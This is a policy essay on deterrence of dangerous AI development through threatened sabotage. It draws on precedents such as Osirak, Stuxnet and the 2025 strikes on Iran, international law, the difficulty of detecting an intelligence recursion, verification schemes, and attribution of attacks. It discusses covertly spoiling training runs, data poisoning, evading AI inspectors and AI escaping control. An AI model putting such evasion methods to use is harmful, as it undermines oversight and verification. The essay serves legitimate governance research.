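Israel's raid on Syria is a better example of success. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert, which American officials later described as an almost finished reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was "very likely" a reactor. Syria denied this, bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Nobody has shown that Syria tried again, so the delay may have been permanent, although the civil war that began less than four years later would have made rebuilding very difficult.

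Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. An attacker who covertly spoiled a rival's training run could use silence in the same way, but this probably wouldn't work after shutting down a data centre that thousands of customers use.

The remaining dispute is about what the Syrian reactor was for. George W. Bush declined to bomb it because American intelligence agencies could not confirm that Syria had a weapons programme, but Israel attacked it on much the same evidence.

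Stuxnet's makers wanted to slow uranium enrichment at Iran's Natanz plant without an air strike. Researchers discovered the software in 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it, but neither government has acknowledged this.

The usual estimate of the damage comes from David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. They concluded in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The figure is uncertain because they inferred it from inspectors' records of machines that Iran had removed, and Iranian centrifuges often broke down anyway.

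Estimates of the delay differ more widely. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, but that other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), argued that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while Stuxnet was supposedly at work. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran by teaching it to protect its plants.

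Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke, installed more and built up its own hacking forces. The attack may have allowed some more time for the negotiations that led to a nuclear agreement in 2015. It did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them, Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, on 22 June. Both governments said they wanted to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran denies wanting one, and American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not think it was building one.

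People were arguing about the damage within days. Donald Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" the three sites. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested in a preliminary report that the damage might be "limited" and the delay a matter of months, according to Michigan Public (2025). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed that report as low-confidence. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected the damage to be "very significant" but stressed that Iran still had the industrial capacity to enrich uranium (UN News, 2025). Albright went further, saying the strikes had "effectively destroyed" Iran's centrifuge programme, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief*.

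Later evidence mostly supports the view that the bombing severely damaged the plants. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, except one at Isfahan whose condition nobody outside Iran knows. But the bombing probably did not destroy Iran's stock of enriched uranium. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further.

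The last step, from 60% enrichment to the 90% that weapons usually need, is short. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the useful kind. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60%, and only about 4 more to reach 90%.

Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme can range from months to years. One kind measures how long Iran would need to make a single bomb from the material it has. American intelligence agencies put this at three to six months before the strikes of June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards, according to Middle East Eye (2026), so the strikes added about six months. The Miami Herald reported in May 2026 that the estimate had not changed after two more months of war.

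Others have estimated how long Iran would need to rebuild its whole programme. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put the delay at three to five years. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for four decades, said in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage might bring only "another two or three years" of delay, because Iran still had the people, the knowledge and most of the equipment.

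Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA and shutting out its inspectors. It agreed to new inspection arrangements in September 2025 but cancelled them two months later. The agency visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but has not returned to the bombed sites. In November it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

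By bombing Iran, the attackers lost information that inspectors could have gathered at the Isfahan plant. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day instead. Seventeen months later, Reuters reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

Satellite images also show Iran building a large underground complex between Isfahan and Natanz since December 2025, according to VTC News' *Mỹ đối mặt nguy cơ đóng cửa chính phủ* (2026), though experts disagree about whether it is for missiles or nuclear work. Trump has threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, another site near Natanz, which is about 100 metres underground. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief,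 Mohammad Eslami, says his country built underground because the United States and Israel threatened to attack. Iranian leaders had other reasons for secrecy, but Iraq also turned to secrecy after it was attacked in 1981.

The strikes of 2025 did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Eight months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and one of their aims was to ensure that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). A preliminary peace deal in June 2026 did not hold. In July Iran attacked American bases and killed three Americans in Jordan, and American officials think hackers linked to Iran were probably behind attacks on more than 100 American water systems, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. By early December the war was nine months old and Trump had said he no longer wanted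 an agreement, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported.

Iran may also have become keener to build a bomb, since Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the country's case for a weapon is growing. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja cited Iran as a state whose nuclear work a stronger power was holding back. Iran is a less attractive example now, because the attackers damaged most of its plants but lost track of its uranium and ended up in a long war.

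### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these countries had nuclear weapons when another state attacked it or considered doing so. If the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, each would be attacking a country that could destroy its cities. Strong conventional forces alone can discourage an attack. Reiter quotes an American general, Gary Luck, who warned that if the United States bombed North Korea's reactors as Israel had bombed Osirak, the North Koreans "will be coming south". The precedents are therefore weak evidence of whether one great power would dare to attack another, and the consequences if it did would probably be worse than in these cases.

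Nuclear programmes are also easier to measure than AI programmes. Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, and which inspectors can weigh. Model weights are files that developers can copy in large numbers. The IAEA lost track of 440 kilograms of uranium once its inspectors left, so nobody should expect to keep track of copied weights after an attack. Advanced chips are more like fissile material, which is why MIRI would control them, but companies also use them for harmless purposes.

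The Osirak reactor was not yet operating when it was attacked, so nobody depended on it. Iran's enrichment plants had an official civilian purpose, but few people relied on them daily. An attack on a data centre that also serves ordinary customers would immediately harm civilians, and the attacked country's government could much more easily persuade its citizens that they were the target.

Two other differences favour sabotage. Iraq could greatly expand its nuclear effort because it had started small, while the leading AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could not easily increase that seventeenfold. $k$ would probably stay closer to 1, so an attack would be less likely to speed the project up. Delays also matter more in AI. A six-month delay made little difference to Iran's long-term prospects, but American AI companies lead Chinese ones by only six to nine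 months.

### Force, self-defence and the word "imminent"

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long argued about whether a state must wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence.

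Those who read Article 51 literally say that a state must wait for an armed attack before using force in self-defence. Many others accept that it may act when an attack is imminent, and they usually start from the case of the *Caroline*. British forces destroyed this American steamer in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". On this test, a state may shoot first at an army that is about to cross its border but may not bomb an unfinished weapon.

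The United States has favoured a looser test since 2002, when the Bush administration argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt to weapons that can kill without warning. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states should also consider how likely and how serious an attack would be, and whether they would have another chance to stop it. The last of these matters most for AI, because a state might have only a few weeks in which it could still disable a rival's project. Critics reply that almost any preventive war could pass such a test, since the attacker can always say that acting later will be harder.

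Israel claimed self-defence after Osirak, but the Security Council unanimously rejected the claim on 19 June 1981. In Resolution 487, the Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The United States voted for the resolution, which imposed no sanctions.

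The condemnation of the 1981 raid did not last. Farley argues in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* that the raid gradually became "respectable", and that this made it easier for the United States to consider preventive attacks. The Council took no action over the raid on Syria in 2007. In 2025 the United States, which had voted to condemn Israel in 1981, told the Council that its own strikes on Iran were collective self-defence. As a permanent member, it could veto any resolution rejecting that claim.

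That does not make the strikes lawful. Just Security's *Why War?* notes that the United States and Iran were still negotiating, if haltingly, when the bombing started. This makes it harder to argue that there was no other choice. Grossi has told the IAEA's board that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or even the threat of one, violates the principles of the UN Charter. The agency's report of November 2026, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, repeats the point. The word "peaceful" leaves room for argument, because the attackers deny that it describes Iran's programme.

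### When a cyberattack counts as force

The Charter does not mention cyberattacks. Most governments treat a cyberattack as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would count as one. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial guide that international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO research centre, uses the same test. The lawyers who wrote the first edition in 2013 agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically damaged equipment.

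They could not agree on whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Most states accept that a victim may respond to an armed attack with force, but after anything less it may usually take only peaceful countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation to the attacker. The United States, however, holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

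Spying, which is on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, breaks no general rule of international law, although the methods may break other rules. Covertly spoiling a training run would probably not be a use of force if it damaged only data. The Lieber Institute reached a similar conclusion about data poisoning. Spoiling the run could still be unlawful interference in another state's affairs. A cyberattack that wrecked a data centre's equipment would probably be a use of force, like Stuxnet. If the cyberattack cut the power to a city and people died, the victim state could plausibly call it an armed attack.

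Covert sabotage is therefore the easiest kind of attack to defend in law. Open cyberattacks are harder to defend but are a better deterrent. A government that wanted its threat to be both visible and lawful would have few options. The victim may also reject these legal categories if it believes that a ruined training run has deprived it of the most important technology in history.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

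A separate body of law governs what states may attack once they are fighting, regardless of whether either side was justified in starting. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows attacks only on military objectives. A building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts this definition, which it interprets more broadly than most of its allies do.

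A data centre that processes targeting information for an army is clearly a lawful target, unlike one that serves only shops and hospitals. Most large data centres do many kinds of work, and lawyers generally accept that military use can turn a shared building into a military objective. The attacker must then take precautions to spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage. For a cloud provider's site, that calculation should include harm to people who lose banking or medical services, though lawyers disagree about how far such losses count.

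A training run is a harder case, because an unfinished model contributes nothing to a war. But the protocol also covers a building's "purpose", which lawyers take to mean its intended future use, so a site where an army was training a model to direct weapons could qualify before the model was ready. A company's general-purpose model might someday have military uses, as might most new technology, but a possible advantage years away does not meet the protocol's requirement of a definite military advantage.

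These rules would apply from the first missile, because an attack by one state on another's territory is enough to begin an armed conflict between them. Following the rules would not make the decision to attack legal, even if the state chose a legitimate target and harmed no civilians.

### Self-defence or coercion?

The RAND researchers call threatened sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence. The two descriptions are compatible, because all deterrence is coercive and a state that defends itself alone acts unilaterally. RAND's phrase is accurate, but it does not settle whether the threat is justified.

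The law on threats is stricter than either side mentions. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that declaring a readiness to use force is illegal if using that force would be illegal. A state could therefore lawfully threaten to bomb a rival's data centre only if bombing it would be lawful. The announcement that Hendrycks wants states to make needs the same legal justification as the attack itself.

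Hendrycks and Khoja base that justification on the rival's ambition, arguing that sabotage can be "proportionate and justifiable" against a state bidding for complete power. This argument faces a serious obstacle under current law, because a state that trains a model on its own territory has not attacked anybody. The court also said in the Nicaragua case that the only legal limits on how heavily a state may arm itself are those it has accepted. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that other states could treat the pursuit of superintelligence as an act of war is a proposal for new law.

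Bethlehem's looser test would most help the case for an attack near the end of an intelligence recursion, when the danger might be probable and enormous and there might be no later chance to prevent it. But the attacker would still have to show that its rival meant to use the system against it. If the ability to do so were enough, every state with a larger army would be a lawful target. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal "preventive sabotage" in their abstract, and preventive action has the least support in law.

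A state would find it harder to claim self-defence if it feared that an AI would escape control, because self-defence is a response to an attack and the developers would not have intended one. It might plead necessity instead. International law sometimes excuses a state for breaking an obligation if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Most lawyers think necessity cannot excuse aggression, so the plea would be more useful to a state that had covertly disabled a training run than to one that had fired missiles.

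The Osirak raid's later reputation lends some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that norms will change. Governments can come to tolerate an attack they once condemned, particularly if they dislike the target and the attack does not lead to war. But Resolution 487 still stands, and tolerance for one raid on Iraq is a weak basis for a rule that would let nuclear powers bomb one another's companies.

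States could give enforcement a firmer legal basis by agreeing on a limit beforehand. A country that broke a treaty on AI would owe the other parties an explanation, and they could lawfully respond with sanctions or other peaceful countermeasures. If they wanted to use force, they could ask the Security Council to authorise it, and they would then not need to argue that a threat was imminent. However, the United States and China can each veto such a request, so this route would not work against either of them.

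## Could states see the danger in time and agree where the line is?

A government that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects has to be able to recognise one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, he argues that MAIM's supporters rely too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of progress. Outsiders can count these, at least roughly. But progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from the same data, which satellites cannot photograph.

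### What outsiders can see

Big data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that analysts can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts in satellite images, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site of that size holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The leading projects are far larger, so a rival should know where they are.

The public record of everything else is patchy. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings that house them for only 15%. It looked only for the largest sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

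A state could also hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that, under demanding conditions, an underwater site could support training on 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei has at Horinger. Analysts could probably follow the construction from space but would struggle to find the finished site. An underground site would be easier to maintain, but the builders would have to disguise the digging. A rival would have the best chance of detecting either site before the chips are running.

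To learn what a site is for, a government needs people inside the company, intercepted messages or stolen files. Arnold thinks this is easier for China than for the United States because security at American laboratories is lax, although China has at least a dozen of them to watch. The United States has to spy on companies that work closely with the Chinese government, which can watch its citizens with few restrictions.

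Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which helps the United States because anybody can test them. Yet the American government has been slow to report what it finds. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) counted only three official assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, with delays of weeks or months. He wants the Department of Commerce to publish them within 72 hours of a model's release. Some of the delay came after the testers had finished, so officials may have known the results sooner. But a model that a laboratory kept to itself would be much harder to judge.

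### Missed dangers and false alarms

Arnold's main example of a missed development is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and equipment than American companies used for comparable models, and credited this partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. They found out because DeepSeek published the model, and a company seeking dominance would have no reason to do that.

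A government can also see a danger that isn't there. Arnold imagines American analysts who notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. If Washington responds with sabotage, it will have attacked a harmless project and may face retaliation.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, because a bid for superintelligence would be rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival begins one in a given year. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would detect a real attempt 80% of the time, and would wrongly report one in 10% of the years without an attempt. When the agency raises the alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

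$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30.$$

Seven in ten alarms would be false, even though the agency is fairly good at its job. It could require stronger evidence before reporting, but it would then miss more real attempts.

A leader who receives such a report can wait for better information or attack at once. Arnold fears that the stakes would push leaders towards attacking, and that each side would know this about the other. A government that expected its rival to attack on thin evidence might attack first. Evidence that a rival's research was going badly would not help much, because a state that wanted to avoid sabotage would have good reason to fake it.

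More spying would reduce the uncertainty but could worsen relations. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to build it, and the target cannot tell whether the spy was looking for early warning or for methods to copy.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that governments would misread one another even without MAIM. Their escalation ladder also helps with false alarms, because a state that is only 30% sure of a threat can choose a response that does limited damage. Spoiling a training run by mistake would be tolerable, unlike a mistaken missile attack. But mild responses take time, and a state that thinks it has only weeks left may skip them.

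### A line without a missile launch

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear power can let its rival own warheads for decades and still know when to respond, because a launch is unmistakable. For countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, the line is building one, which is also fairly clear. AI has no equivalent event, so a state can use salami slicing, advancing in steps too small for any one of them to clearly justify a response.

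MAIM's supporters propose an intelligence recursion as the line. Because Hendrycks and colleagues use the term only for fully autonomous research, a laboratory that reports having automated part of its research has not crossed the line, however large the part. The word "fully" makes the definition clear, but it also leaves a great deal of room below the line. Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times faster than people do. If it does all the work, research goes ten times faster. If people still do 1% of the work at the old speed, research goes

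$$\frac{1}{0.01 + 0.99/10} \approx 9.2$$

times faster. A rival would have almost as much to fear from this laboratory, which could truthfully say that it had not begun a recursion.

Governments could instead set the limit at some share of the work being done by AI, such as half, but they would have to agree on what to count. AI might write nearly all of a laboratory's code, run most of its experiments and choose none of its projects. A better test might be whether people still decide what to study and approve the design of each new model. But a company could pass that test by appointing someone who approves every design.

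Outsiders would find any of these tests hard to apply, because only a laboratory's staff and people who have read its internal messages know how it does its research. Companies may publish figures for how much of their research they have automated, but they choose what to measure. They also have a motive to exaggerate when they are seeking investors and to understate once they fear sabotage.

Rivals would also have to notice a recursion in time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja take Abecassis's warning about the speed of a recursion to mean days to weeks. They reply that, in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. Nobody has seen a recursion, so these projections depend on assumptions about how much the need for chips, experiments and remaining human work would slow it down.

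Even the longer estimate leaves less time than it seems to. Suppose a rival needs six weeks to become confident that a recursion has begun and two more to decide and act. Its response would come five weeks too late if the recursion takes three weeks, and with about four months to spare if it takes six months. But with research going ten times faster, the leader would gain eighty weeks of ordinary progress in the eight weeks before the first attack, about twice its present lead over China.

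Gradual automation could help, because it would give rivals a reason to watch a laboratory closely well before the recursion began. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to be a useful line. In that case, they say, states could enforce an earlier line using the inspections they had already set up.

A limit on the computing power used for training, the earlier line that MIRI wants, is easier to check than a limit on automated research. But it would not stop developers from making a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power to work through each problem.

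Remler uses "red lines" in yet another sense. He wants the United States to judge Chinese models by what they can do, such as run a cyberattack campaign without human help, rather than by how far they trail American ones. Crossing one of his lines would call for warnings, testing and cooperation with allies, not sabotage. MAIM's supporters care about the size of the gap, so a Chinese model that could run such a campaign but was eight months behind the best American one would cross Remler's line but not MAIM's. American officials who warned China about "red lines" would need to explain which kind they meant.

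### Leaving the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. A precise limit would show an opponent exactly how far it could go, so leaving the line vague can make a cautious opponent stay well away from it. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that courts routinely apply words such as "reasonable" and that people still obey the law.

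The power grid is a weaker precedent than they suggest. If a cyberattack cut off electricity to several states, Washington would know at once that something serious had happened, even if it had to work out who was responsible. American policy is vague about how much damage would bring a nuclear response. With AI, a government would also be unsure whether the forbidden act had taken place. American policy on Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to explain how deterrence works, differs from AI in the same way. The United States is deliberately vague about what it would do if China invaded, but everybody would recognise an invasion.

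A rival gains little from blacking out American cities in peacetime, so its restraint may not owe much to the threat of retaliation. Superintelligence could bring enormous gains, and a state that wanted it would have a strong incentive to test a vague limit. In law, a judge decides what "reasonable" means and both parties have to accept the ruling, but the United States and China have no such judge.

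Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague. They think a threat to attack anyone who reaches "AGI" would be useless, because people disagree about what the term means. They see ambiguity as a starting point from which governments would talk regularly and say how they would respond to particular developments. If talks failed, a state could use a mild attack to signal that its rival had gone too far. The signal would work only if the victim noticed the attack, knew who was behind it and understood which of its many projects had prompted it.

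A vague threat also has to reach the private companies that decide how to run their research, and they may not know which of their experiments a foreign government considers intolerable. A company that took the threat seriously might give up harmless work while a less careful competitor continued.

### Checking instead of spying

Governments could agree to let one another check what their data centres are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this at the scale of thousands of chips running for months. The RAND working paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

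Three of the six rely on people. States could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview laboratory staff and continue to spy. None of this needs new technology, so states could start with little preparation. How well it would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported one would take a particularly large risk, since Chinese law obliges every citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services.

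The other three rely on equipment. Security features inside a chip could record what it does. Separate devices could copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with what the owner has declared. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use while trusted computers reran part of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Many of these devices do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round these measures until researchers make substantial progress.

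A more limited use of chip security is to check where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This works only if the owner cannot copy the chip's secret identifying code and use it in another machine. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure mechanisms of this kind were at least two years away and suggested physical inspections in the meantime. A location check could expose smuggling or a hidden data centre, but it would not show what the chip was computing.

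States could also track chips from the factory. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think states could track every new chip into a monitored building. Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem, because inspectors would first have to find them. Finding them becomes harder as better methods let smaller clusters do dangerous work. MIRI's draft treaty would regulate clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that analysts can reliably find from space.

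Under the draft treaty, inspectors would continuously monitor the sites they knew about, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose work the inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues compare this to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a government inspector is present. The comparison shows that an industry can operate under permanent inspection, but slaughterhouses do not have to admit inspectors from a rival state.

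To solve that problem, Hendrycks proposes an AI inspector that reports only whether a site complies, and researchers have begun to work out how one might operate. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a language model that examines private files inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The model answers a human verifier's questions about the files without passing the files on. A small model can run entirely inside the enclave, but for harder questions the system sends requests to a more capable outside model, so the inspected party has to trust the company that runs it. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to send its laboratories' secrets to a company in the other country.

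Such an inspector can judge only the files it receives. A laboratory could show it a harmless project and run a different one, so someone would have to check that the files matched what the chips had done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing monitoring hardware in each country's data centres and running the private checks in a separate data centre that both sides have verified. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment. For now, the United States and China mostly have to rely on satellites and spies.

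### Lessons from the nuclear test ban

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes settled a dispute with a single measurement. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable instrument for AI. Researchers who study the inside of a model cannot yet prove to one another's satisfaction what it will do.

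States may fail to agree even if they have good instruments. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, recounts the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept rather than on the seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

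Suppose fifty suspicious tremors occurred each year and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. If one tremor was a secret test, inspectors would have a 6% chance of finding it with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. If five were tests, the chances of catching at least one would rise to about 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. Inspections therefore work much better against a state that has to cheat repeatedly. A state that needed only one successful recursion would be closer to the case of a single secret test, although a recursion lasting months would give inspectors more than one opportunity to detect it.

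Daley draws three warnings from this history. First, an inspector who learns enough to confirm compliance may also learn secrets. In a data centre, these could include how a laboratory organises its research, which sites do military work and where the bottlenecks are. Second, advances in analysis increase this risk, because a rival could store records that look harmless and use better AI to extract more from them years later. Third, governments decide for political reasons what counts as adequate verification, so opponents of an agreement can always point to some way of cheating that inspectors might miss.

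These problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying releases less information, which leaves its rival with more doubts. The rival's politicians then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Under MAIM, each side's inspectors would also work for a government that had threatened to disable the site. Knowing where the bottlenecks are would help that government choose a target. Hendrycks and colleagues might welcome this, since they want projects to remain vulnerable, but the country admitting the inspectors probably would not.

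Daley's remedy is monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond compliance and lets the inspected side see what the inspectors have collected and kept. He also wants scientists from both countries to test the methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for monitoring nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

He thinks states would agree more readily to declare large training runs in advance than to limit them. Each side could go on developing AI but would be less likely to be taken by surprise. Yet he doubts that a leading state would agree even to this if it expected its lead to become permanent, which is the situation MAIM is meant to address. Hendrycks and Khoja would use the threat of sabotage to change that state's mind.

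Any agreement would also have to work quickly. Daley observes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the model, their findings come too late to serve as a warning. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a complaint could take about a week to lead to an inspection. That would be fast enough for a recursion lasting six months, but one lasting a few days would be over before the inspectors arrived.

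## Attributing sabotage

After an act of sabotage, the victim's government has to establish that there was an attack and who was behind it, which investigators call attribution. A missile is easy to attribute because satellites and radar can trace it to its launch site, but a spoiled training run is much harder.

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates three questions: which machine an attack came from, which person was at the keyboard, and who was ultimately responsible. A government that wants to retaliate needs to answer the third, which is partly a matter of legal and political judgement.

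### How investigators identify an attacker

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how American investigators attribute cyberattacks. They begin with the attacker's methods, the malicious software and what it did. Then they look for the infrastructure behind the attack, such as the servers that controlled the software. They compare their findings with what agencies and security companies know about possible attackers and their motives, and consider other suspects. Lin also lists informants, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics as sources of evidence.

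Investigators usually attach a level of confidence to their conclusion. High confidence means they have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, but somebody else could be responsible. Low confidence means the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps.

The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows how a government can attribute sabotage. It resembles sabotage of a rival AI programme because a state damaged a foreign company's computers over a project it disliked, in this case a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The attack came to light on 24 November, when hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers. The FBI blamed North Korea 25 days later. It cited internet addresses linked to North Korea and similarities between the software used in the attack and earlier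 North Korean software, but withheld other evidence to protect its sources.

The FBI blamed North Korea within a month of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, partly because American spies were already watching the country. North Korea denied responsibility, and some independent experts suspected a former employee. In January 2015 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had broken into North Korean networks years earlier, and that its evidence had helped to convince Barack Obama that North Korea was responsible. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018.

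States have become better at attributing cyber attacks. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls attribution tedious but argues that, contrary to conventional wisdom, governments and companies have traced much of the significant activity. The Congressional Research Service lists 44 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the US government has publicly attributed to states. But no such list can include attacks that the victims mistook for ordinary faults, and the most successful covert sabotage of a training run would look like an ordinary fault.

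A government may also know who attacked it but be unable to convince anybody else. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some official accusations mention evidence or how certain the government is. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* explains that states often rely on intelligence they will not share, so doubts persist. A government that accused China of ruining an American training run might have to reveal how it spies on China, or ask its allies to believe the accusation without seeing the evidence.

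### Whether MAIM needs attribution

Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, partly because attribution would be difficult. The victim of a nuclear attack would know whom to strike back at. But advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, they argue, and an autonomous swarm might have no clear operator to punish.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can discourage a state from racing whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage. This is a good answer as far as the racer's decision is concerned. A state that expects somebody to disable its project has less reason to start, whoever that somebody is. Suppose that three rivals each have a 40% chance of stopping the project, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

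$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78.$$

The leader does not need to know which rival will sabotage it. However, each rival may hold back in the hope that another will take the risk. If that halved each rival's chance of acting to 20%, the chance that at least one acts would fall to about 49%.

Weak attribution even makes the threat easier to believe, because a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has less to fear. Let $B$ be what a rival gains from sabotage, $L$ what it would lose if the victim retaliated, and $t$ the chance that the victim traces the attack and retaliates. Sabotage pays when

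$$B > tL.$$

If a rival would lose three times as much from retaliation as it gained from sabotage, the victim would have to trace and punish more than a third of attacks to deter them. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative to MAIM, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, therefore depends more on attribution than MAIM does. Attribution does not have to be certain, though. Lin points out that attackers cannot be sure of staying hidden either, and that this risk makes it possible to deter them.

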